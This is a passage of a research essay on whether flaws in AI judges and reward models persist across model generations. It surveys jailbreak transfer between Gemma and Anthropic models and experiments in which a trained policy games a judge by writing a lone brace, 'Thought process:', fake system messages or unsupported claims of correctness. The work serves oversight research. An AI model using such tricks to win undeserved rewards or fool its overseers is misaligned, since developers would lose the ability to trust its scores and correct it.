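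Tamber and colleagues then retrained this reward model to resist particular classes of attack, but some weaknesses remained. Training against inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.03 percent, but left natural-looking word swaps succeeding 98 percent of the time. Training against word swaps chosen using the model's gradients cut the success rate of those swaps from 95 to 68 percent, and that of typing errors to 74 percent, but hardly affected natural-looking swaps. Even combining four kinds of training left natural-looking swaps succeeding 97 percent of the time, although the attacker needed 83 edits on average, up from 49.

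The natural-looking swaps are therefore the most persistent weakness in this reward model. They don't require access to its internals, and a red team that concentrated on gradient-based attacks, as much earlier research did, could easily overlook them. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, since on two preference benchmarks the average accuracy of all the retrained versions was within about half a percentage point of the original's.

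### Attacks that move between judges

A successor usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. Testing whether attacks transfer between unrelated judges shows how much a weakness depends on the particular model. In 2024, Raina, Liusie and Gales searched for short phrases that would raise a judge's score for any text containing them. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* reports that phrases found using one model also inflated the scores given by other judges. Judges that gave absolute scores were much more vulnerable than judges that compared two texts.

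Later results depend heavily on the kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks, including the 2024 method, on four judges of machine translation. A fixed combination of several simple manipulations was the most effective on every judge by every measure. Methods that search through a vocabulary or use a model's internals transferred poorly and on average failed to inflate scores, though Li and colleagues limited the search effort and a longer search might have done better. Still, attacks that exploit what judges have in common, such as reading instructions and submitted answers in the same prompt, appear to transfer better than attacks tuned to one model.

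Maloyan and Namiot tested whether attacks that had worked on one judge also worked on others. They describe the success rate between open judges, 50.5 to 62.6 percent, as high transferability, which suggests that the judges share weaknesses. A stricter test would compare this rate with how often each attack works on a judge in general, which they also measured. If two judges tend to fail on the same inputs, an attack that has fooled one should fool the other more often than it fools judges in general.

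| Attack | Success on open judges | Same, after working on another open judge | Success on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Same, after working on an open judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Long, rare words first | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Misleading context | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Adaptive search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

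Among the open judges, an attack's success on one judge made almost no difference to its chance of fooling another, except that the adaptive attack did worse because the search had tuned it to a different judge. On the two stronger judges, attacks that had already worked elsewhere did slightly worse than usual. The class of attack clearly transfers, since direct instructions fooled every judge some of the time, but success on one judge seems to be little evidence that the same input will fool another. Maloyan and Namiot tested only five judges, all now several generations old, and their transfer figures don't separate individual pairs of judges, so closely related judges could behave differently.

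### Do capable models make the same mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It proposed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). If mistakes do become more similar, transfer may increase in future, because a weakness found in one capable overseer may also exist in others.

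Raw agreement would be a misleading measure, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. CAPA therefore compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracies alone would produce:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, meaning the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and so takes account of near misses. The chance agreement, c_exp, is what independent models would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, then

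c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and assign probability 1 to every answer they choose. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they fail on the same 20 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 8 of them, they agree on 88 questions and their CAPA is about 0.65. If two other such models each answer 95 questions correctly and never fail on the same one, they agree on 90 questions. Their CAPA is about −0.03, despite the higher raw agreement.

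The trend does not show that successors inherit weaknesses, because it comes from comparing capable models with each other. A strong successor could make the same mistakes as other strong models and very different ones from its weak predecessor. Red-teaming one strong overseer would then help predict the failures of another, but red-teaming the weak one would become less useful. To show inheritance, researchers would have to compare the weak and strong models directly.

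Ordinary questions also don't show how a model handles inputs designed to fool it. R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify correctly judged 97.9 and 98.5 percent of the same kind of ordinary maths answers. On a common set of answers, two judges with those accuracies must agree at least 96 percent of the time. Yet R1-Distill-Verifier accepts a lone brace as the answer to 63 percent of problems, while xVerify accepts it on at most 0.4 percent. Similar verdicts on ordinary answers therefore don't guarantee shared vulnerabilities, though a high overlap in ordinary mistakes might still come with them.

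Two models may learn the same mistake from the same web pages, so even real overlap would not prove that one had passed the weakness to the other. In iterated amplification, a weakness can pass more directly because the predecessor's verdicts become the successor's training data. A red team should expect more overlap there than between models from unrelated developers, but the CAPA trend alone doesn't show how much more.

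Committees of judges give some indirect evidence about shared failures, since voting helps less when the members fail together. Maloyan and Namiot found that committees that mixed different kinds of model resisted attacks better than committees of one kind. Their most effective attack fooled a mixed committee of five only 26.8 percent of the time. Maloyan suggests that the members' errors are less correlated, but this cannot fully explain the figure. If the five judges failed independently at their individual rates, the attack would fool a majority about 66 percent of the time. If the attacker instead tuned the attack to the small Gemma judge, and it transferred to the others at the rates in the table, the figure would still be about 54 percent. Something else about the committees must have helped, so they are weak evidence about how much the judges' failures overlap.

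A direct test of inheritance would count the problems that fool both a predecessor and its successor. If R1-Distill-Verifier and its base model accepted the lone brace independently of each other, both would accept it on about 8 percent of all problems (63 percent of the base model's 13 percent). The same attack would still work on the verifier, but knowing which problems it fooled the base model on would not help predict where it would fool the verifier. If the overlap were instead close to 13 percent, the verifier would have kept nearly all of the base model's mistakes and added many more.

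## What changes between successive generations of chat models

Developers keep releasing new versions of chat models, so researchers can run the same tests on a model and its replacement and compare the failures. But in most of these tests, the attackers are users trying to get answers the model should refuse to give, which is only analogous to getting an overseer to approve work it should reject. Users also don't train on a chat model's answers the way a policy trains on an overseer's scores.

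### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra ran the same automated search against four generations of Gemma. Google released these models between 2024 and 2026, and they grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters. The search starts from 400 harmful requests and varies them. It stores the best attack for each combination of strategy (such as role-play), text encoding and harm category, so it looks for many different weaknesses instead of the single most effective attack. An attack succeeds if a small Llama model labels the answer as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation with different random seeds.

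On average, the stored attacks succeeded 21.3 percent of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0 percent on Gemma 2, 33.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent on Gemma 4. The rise on Gemma 3 was not predictable from the first two results. Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable to the original requests without any search (11.3 percent, against about 5 percent for each of the others). Mitra suspects that adding image understanding to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but can't rule out other changes in training. Gemma 4 also has image understanding, but the stored attacks succeeded least often on it.

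The low transfer rates of 1.4 to 7.9 percent come from replaying each generation's stored attacks on the other generations. Most of the stored attacks had never worked, so these figures understate the carry-over rate, which is the share of successful attacks that still work on another generation. For example, 33.7 percent of the attacks stored for Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 3, and 2.4 percent worked on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, the carry-over rate would be only about 7 percent. By the same calculation, the rate from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 could be as high as 35 percent.

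The replayed attacks avoided a refusal much more often, 44 to 46 percent of the time on Gemma 3, but most of the resulting answers were harmless. The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, which overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. Mitra corrected this in the second version, dated November 2026.

As with KataGo, replaying fixed attacks may miss weaknesses that a small change to the attack would expose. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on early Grok models often worked on later ones with minimal changes, but did not measure how often.

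### Which harm categories persisted

Mitra's results by harm category allow a rough test of coverage, with the categories standing in for failure classes.

| Harm category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Illegal activity | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
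| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The search can store the same number of attacks in each category, so these rates are roughly proportional to the number of successful attacks. The search found successful attacks on Gemma 2 in six of the seven categories, and those six categories account for about 99 percent of the successful attacks on Gemma 3.

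But a team with limited time would concentrate on the worst categories. Gemma 2's worst three were cybercrime, copyright and illegal activity, which accounted for only half of the successful attacks on Gemma 3 and a third of those on Gemma 4. Most of the rest were in misinformation, which ranked fourth on Gemma 2. Cybercrime ranked first on the first three generations and then almost disappeared.

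Even the 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. Mitra took the seven harm categories from an existing benchmark, so every failure had to fall into one of them. The categories also group failures by subject, and two attacks on the same subject may work for different reasons.

The search results varied a lot from run to run. In the three runs on Gemma 2, attacks on cybercrime succeeded 11.1, 80.6 and 50.0 percent of the time, so a team that made only one run could have badly misjudged the model's main weakness. Some of the apparent change between generations may be chance variation of this kind. All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher overall success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to give a p-value below 0.10, even when their results don't overlap. Mitra therefore doesn't claim statistical significance.

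The judge's labels are also uncertain. A larger Llama model rechecked 52 answers and confirmed 34 of the judge's 46 harmful labels. Across all 52, the two judges' agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The larger model confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels for cybercrime but only 6 of 9 for misinformation.

The rates also depend on the attacker's strength. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) used an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and it eventually got harmful answers from the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on all 100 test requests. That result isn't directly comparable with Mitra's 33.7 percent, because the attack could try up to six conversations per request. Still, Gemma 4's low rate might not hold against a stronger attack. Changing how a model runs can also affect the rate as much as changing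 its generation. The same attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but on 42 percent of requests to the version that reasons before it answers.

### Methods that persist and subjects that change

Results for other model families conflict on whether newer models are safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that violations fell consistently with release date for Claude and GPT but less clearly for Gemini and Qwen. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks became more successful on newer GPT and Claude models and less successful on newer Qwen and Pixtral models. The increase for GPT came from attacks that included images, while text-only attacks on GPT became slightly less successful.

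*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) separated the method of attack from the subject of the request. The study tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. Only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive generations. Five judge models from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 5.76 percent of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1.

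The two kinds of attack were adaptive search, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a request and pursues the most promising versions, and one-shot persuasion, which rewords the request once. Franco also tried static obfuscation on the two older models. This disguises a request with a fixed method, such as an encoding.

| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
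| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Static obfuscation, all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5 gave no answer to 44 percent of the attempts in the matched comparison, which explains much of its advantage under adaptive search. The rates for answered attempts are more relevant to overseers, because an overseer normally has to return a verdict.

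By those rates, adaptive search worked about equally well on all three models, so a red team that had attacked Fable 5 would have been right to expect it to work on Fable 5.1. Static obfuscation had nearly stopped working on the two older models, succeeding 97 times in almost 94,000 attempts. The same team would probably have dismissed one-shot persuasion as harmless, but it worked almost as well as adaptive search on Fable 5.1.

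The subjects of the failures changed more. Opus 4.8 failed most often on technical requests, such as phishing and ransomware (26.7 percent) and exploit development (21.9 percent), where both Fable models had failure rates at or near zero. Fable 5 failed most often on misinformation (21.7 percent), and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6 percent) and white-collar crime (31.7 percent). The three broad categories that accounted for 63 percent of Fable 5's failures accounted for 49 percent of Fable 5.1's, while the share from criminal and economic requests grew from 8 to 21 percent.

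The child safety results show why a team needs to track both the attack method and the subject. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successful attacks in this category fell from 76 to 41 under adaptive search but rose from 1 to 34 under persuasion. The total hardly changed, from 77 to 75, although Franco takes the fall under adaptive search as a sign that targeted repair works.

Part of the overall rise may come from the newer attacker model that Franco used on Fable 5.1. He didn't retest Fable 5 with it, so he trusts the direction of the change but not its size. A stronger attacker wouldn't explain why successes on child safety fell under adaptive search. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 no matter how many judges had to agree, but its ranking against Opus 4.8 changed with that threshold. Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two judges were enough.

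### Why attacks pass between similar models

One explanation for attacks that keep working is that the models represent their inputs in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured the similarity of two models as follows:

1. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers.
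2. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity in the same model.
3. They divided the number of these pairings that the models had in common by the number that appeared in either model.

If two models each have 100 neighbours for a prompt and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct neighbours, or 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't simply reflect which requests the models refuse.

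Angell and colleagues then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each combination from every model. An attack's strength on a model is the average harmfulness of the ten answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the most harmful answer scores at least 0.5. For each pair of models, they calculated how often an attack that succeeded on the first model was stronger on the second than an attack that failed on the first. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

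In every pair of highly similar models, an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other well. The same was true of some dissimilar pairs, so attacks can also transfer for reasons other than similarity. Transfer and similarity were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers made some models more alike. They trained a student model to imitate the responses of a teacher from another family to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the student on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong attacks on the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

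This matters for iterated amplification because distillation also trains one system on another's answers. The successor might inherit a weakness even if nobody trains it on the cases where the overseer failed. However, Angell and colleagues measured transfer from student to teacher, and a red team that attacks an early overseer needs its attacks to transfer from teacher to student. Transfer may differ between the two directions even though similarity doesn't. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity during training, so similarity at one layer can't fully explain it.

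Successors made by fine-tuning should stay especially close to the original. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks developed on a base model transferred significantly better to its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models did.

The low replay rates between Gemma generations seem to conflict with these results. One possible reason is that most of the attacks Mitra replayed had been weak on the original model, and strong attacks are the ones predicted to transfer. Another is that he judged a single answer to each attack, while Angell and colleagues used the most harmful of ten. Gemma 3 also had a new architecture, so the generations may differ more internally than their shared name suggests.

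Knowing that two models share a developer is a poor substitute for measuring how similar they are. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used models that gave similar answers to predict how often attacks would succeed on a new model. Combined with a direct test on only five prompts, this method was more accurate than the average success rate for the same developer's other models. It worked even when they compared answers to harmless prompts, which suggests that it captures a model's general tendency to comply rather than its particular weaknesses. A developer could use such a method to estimate a successor's overall failure rate, but not to identify the specific failures.

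### Insecure code across versions

De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) looked beyond jailbreaks in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, examining whether newer models write safer code. They tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions per family, on 119 programming tasks. The prompts don't mention security, but each task gives the model a chance to introduce a known type of weakness. One test checks whether the program works, and another runs it on a malicious input. These weakness types are closer to failure classes than harm categories are, because each describes a particular mistake.

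On a single attempt, the newest flagship in every family wrote programs that both worked and were secure more often than the oldest did. For Google's flagships, the size of the drop in insecure programs depends on the measure. The share of programs that worked rose from 69 to 94 percent, while the share that worked but were insecure barely changed, from about 31 to 28 percent of all programs. As a share of working programs, insecure ones fell from roughly 45 to 30 percent.

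Two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting, persisted in nearly every model. In log injection, the program writes outside text to a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Response splitting is a similar mistake in the headers of a web response. OpenAI's GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but the company's newest models lost part of that gain. In every family, finding either weakness in the first version would have correctly predicted it in the latest.

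Other weaknesses appeared or grew in later models. OpenAI's earliest models in the study never produced an out-of-bounds read, a memory error, in their working programs, but its newest ones do. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also became more vulnerable to inputs that exhaust a computer's resources. On that task, earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newer ones treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a search pattern that can take an extremely long time to match if badly chosen. The more sophisticated solution introduced a weakness that the plain search didn't have, much as Arbital's argument about wider options predicts.

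Some weaknesses came mainly from the tools the models used. When a task involved loading data from an untrusted file, 80 percent of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python prompt imports a library with an unsafe loading option, which the models usually copied, while the JavaScript library is safe by default. A later model would probably keep making this mistake until someone changed the prompt or the library. An overseer's instructions could preserve a weakness in the same way.

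Cannavale and colleagues earlier found the same two persistent weaknesses in GPT, Claude and Llama on the same tasks, so the weaknesses aren't unique to these seven families. The results for individual weaknesses are less certain, because several depend on only one or two tasks. Newer models may also have seen the tasks during training, which could exaggerate their improvement but wouldn't explain the failures that remain.

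### Upgrading a grader

Models that grade search results are closer to overseers, and they also lose some correct verdicts when developers upgrade them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded more accurately overall than version 3.1, but got wrong 5.7 percent of the cases the older version got right. The loss from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 was 6.7 percent with the same prompt. A different prompt led to much higher losses for nearly all model families. Nobody was trying to fool these graders, so the figures don't show how their resistance to attack changed.

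Developers may also struggle to predict which verdicts an upgrade will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five updates within model families and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of regressions on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to answers worked better on harder maths and code. The old model's confidence alone couldn't explain which answers changed, so a developer with only the old grader would have had little warning of the new one's mistakes.

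## Why the model being trained decides which flaw matters

A grader's mistake does harm in training only if the policy, the model being trained, produces the output that triggers it. For example, a grader might accept any answer written in Latin, but a policy that never writes Latin would never be rewarded for it and so couldn't learn to exploit this mistake. Even with a complete list of a new grader's mistakes, then, developers wouldn't know which ones would do harm in training.

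Lyu and colleagues capture this with a measure called exposure. It multiplies the overseer's false-positive rate for a given kind of bad output by the policy's propensity, which is how often the policy produces that output before it trains against the overseer. They express exposure as the number of undeserved rewards to expect in one training step. Their policy writes 256 responses per step, so

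exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

### When the most accepted flaw comes second

Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges Lyu and colleagues used, accepts the bare phrase "Thought process:" more often than a lone opening brace. A red team that attacked only the judge would expect a policy to exploit the phrase first. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced 40 with a brace and 20 with the phrase, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. They then measured how often it produced each string, and trained it against the judge.

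| | Lone brace | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity before training | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure (undeserved rewards per step) | 4.33 | 1.46 |
| Step at which exploitation began | 40 | 50 |

The policy wrote the brace almost four times as often as the phrase, and this outweighed the phrase's higher acceptance rate. In a second run with a different random seed, the policy again began exploiting the brace at step 40, and the phrase at step 170.

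Propensity alone can also mislead. With another judge, the policy wrote fake system messages in 1.87 percent of responses and claimed that its answer was correct, without showing any working, in 1.40 percent. But the judge accepted the unsupported claim 90 percent of the time and the fake message only 30 percent of the time, and the policy exploited the unsupported claim first.

Lyu and colleagues ran six tests of this kind, choosing each pair of flaws so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw was exploited first in all six. The false-positive rate predicted the wrong flaw in four tests, and propensity predicted the wrong flaw in the other two.

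### The 36 main runs

In the main experiment, all 14 families of bad answers competed. Each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every family had each share once. A judge's false-positive rates are the same whichever version it trains, so if the versions exploit different flaws, the cause must be propensity or chance.

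Each run lasted 300 steps. A flaw counted as exploited once the share of the policy's test outputs that were wrong in the way the flaw allowed, and that the judge accepted, had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. A checker hidden from the policy identified the wrong answers. Twenty-four runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded flaws.

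The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, none of which were controls. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, that flaw had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, which suggests that the policy needs a certain number of undeserved rewards before it learns to exploit a flaw. By the time exploitation began, the policy had received between 234 and 804 such rewards from each flaw. In the runs with the first four judges, the policy did not learn to exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92. That cut-off correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit any flaw in 8 of 9 runs with the three other judges.

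A red team that studied only the judges would still have had a good shortlist of the flaws that get exploited, but a poor guide to which one comes first. In the runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate alone does so 93.7 percent of the time.

The runs also help explain an earlier result. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier until training collapsed, but training against its less accurate base model remained stable. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited the verifier in all three seeds and the base model in one. Both judges trained the same starting policy in each seed, so the verifier's higher false-positive rates account for the difference. False-positive rates can't explain why the base model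 failed in only one seed, because the base model's rates were the same in all three. That was the only seed in which its highest exposure passed 1.92. A red team could have called the base model safe or unsafe depending on which version of the policy it used.

These results come from one small policy, trained on maths problems with whole-number answers and monitored for 14 known kinds of bad answer. A larger policy might find others. The seeding is also artificial. The original policy almost never produced these answers, and without seeding it never began to exploit them. In the main runs, the seeded answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, although the six tests with two flaws needed only 3 to 3.8 percent. The 12 runs with exploitation started from just three versions of the policy, so they are less independent than 12 separately started runs would be.

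### Why the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems

In all 12 runs, the policy was training on hard problems, which its original version had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never exploited a flaw on easy problems, which the original version had solved five to seven times in eight, even when a flaw's exposure was as high as 9.4. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

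The training method offers an explanation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares answers to the same problem with each other. The policy writes eight answers, and each gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer has an advantage of

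√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Suppose an exploit is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts. Then q, the fraction of answers accepted, is 0.125, and the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, q is 0.75 and the advantage is about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and almost two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

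The judge sometimes rejects an exploit, which then gets a negative advantage. On average, training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts the lone brace far more often than the average answer to a hard problem, but only about as often as the average answer to an easy one, so the policy gains little by writing a brace on easy problems.

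The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which weakens the comparison. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in five much more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In text-based games, most of them cheated more often as the task became harder. The models weren't being trained during the games, so group comparisons at that stage can't be the reason. They may cheat more when honest play is less likely to succeed.

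Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that the policy can't yet do well, so much of the training would be on problems that are hard for the policy. A red team might prefer to test an early overseer on easy problems, because people can check the answers. If a policy trained on easy problems without exploiting any flaw in the overseer, that would be weak evidence about how it would behave on hard ones.

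### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, all on hard problems, with one flaw blocked in each, and recorded their predictions before training. In two of these runs, they blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate. In both, the policy exploited the same flaw first as it had without the block, so fixing what looked like the judge's worst weakness didn't change the outcome.

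In the other two runs, they blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited first. With R1-Distill-Verifier as the judge, the policy moved to the flaw with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge, they predicted that the policy would move to fake system messages, but it moved to unsupported claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the fake messages 30 percent of the time, barely more than its 26 percent acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so the policy gained little from the fake messages.

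Exposure therefore gave the right prediction in three of the four runs, propensity alone in two, and the false-positive rate alone in none. Blocking the strategy that originally won delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The nearest unblocked strategy problem would predict this, but here the researchers could usually name the next strategy in advance. A red team could use the same ranking to decide which flaws to repair together.

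### Takeovers later in training

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In the example with the brace and the phrase, the policy exploited the brace first but had switched to the phrase by step 300. The policy also switched to the second flaw in three of the four low-dose tests in which that flaw had the higher false-positive rate. It began exploiting the second flaw 10, 20 and 130 steps after it began exploiting the first, although the second flaw's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

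Group comparisons can also explain these takeovers. At first, the judge rejects most answers in the group, so either trick beats the average, and the policy learns the one that earns rewards sooner. Once most answers in the group use the brace, the average acceptance rate approaches 69 percent. The brace then no longer has an advantage, but the phrase, accepted 86 percent of the time, does. The policy will switch to the phrase if it still writes it occasionally. In the fourth test, the policy had stopped producing the answer with the higher acceptance rate altogether, so it stayed with the first exploit.

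Across Lyu and colleagues' experiments, six runs had a later exploit, and in each the later flaw had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. As training goes on, the judge's weaknesses may therefore become a better guide to which flaw the model exploits. Blocking the flaw the judge accepts most often did not affect the first exploit in the two runs where it was tried, but it could still prevent a later exploit from taking over.

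### The same overseer with a different policy

When the policy changes, an audit of the overseer can become outdated even if the overseer stays the same. Suppose the overseer of the security reports has two flaws. It sometimes accepts descriptions of logs that the model never opened, and it sometimes accepts reassuring wording as evidence. The early policy can rarely write a convincing description of an unread log, but the later policy can. The successor overseer then halves both false-positive rates.

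| All figures invented | Early overseer, early policy | Early overseer, later policy | Successor, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread logs: propensity | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Unread logs: false-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Unread logs: exposure | 0.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Reassuring wording: propensity | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Reassuring wording: false-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Reassuring wording: exposure | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

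The successor overseer is better on both counts, but the later policy would probably exploit it sooner than the early policy would have exploited the predecessor, and through a different flaw. An early red team could have found both flaws and measured their false-positive rates correctly, but if it had sampled only the early policy, it would have been wrong about which flaw to worry about.

Research on real verifiers supports this concern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. One verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. That test took place outside training. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with reference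 answers get worse in the same way as a policy improves.

Distillation can also raise propensity. In another study they reviewed, researchers trained six models on examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. In iterated amplification, a model distilled from wrongly approved answers may already produce the outputs that the overseer accepts too easily when training on the overseer's scores begins. Developers could lower exposure by removing the wrongly approved answers from the training data, even before they repair the overseer.

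The overseer's score might not reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits a verifier's acceptance rate into accepted correct answers and accepted hacks, and shows that the total and the hacked share can rise together. For example, the acceptance rate might triple from 20 percent (18 correct and 2 hacked) to 60 percent (15 correct and 45 hacked) while the policy becomes less accurate.

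Measuring propensity again for each new policy takes fairly few samples. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000, about 5 percent of the responses in one training run. If a known kind of bad answer appears in none of them, its exposure is at most 0.19, with 95 percent confidence. The early team's list of flaws and false-positive rates can help the later team decide what to look for, as long as somebody also tests the successor.

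But low exposure doesn't guarantee safety. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly, so its accuracy levelled off below that of a policy trained with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracies at 64.3 and 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the perfect checker.

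Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the policy's other answers. Rewarding a trigger that tends to appear in worse answers makes training collapse if the trigger is common, but if it is rare, it usually disappears. A rare trigger that tends to appear in better answers can become common, because the policy learns it along with the correct work. As the policy improves, it can therefore trigger a flaw more often, even if that flaw looked harmless at the start.

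A stricter checker can even train a worse policy. One version accepted wrong sums that were close to the true answer in either direction. When the researchers halved this range by accepting errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up less accurate. The original version had stopped the policy from improving, while the stricter one apparently pushed it to err consistently in one direction. Choosing the checker with the lower initial error rate would therefore have produced the less accurate policy.

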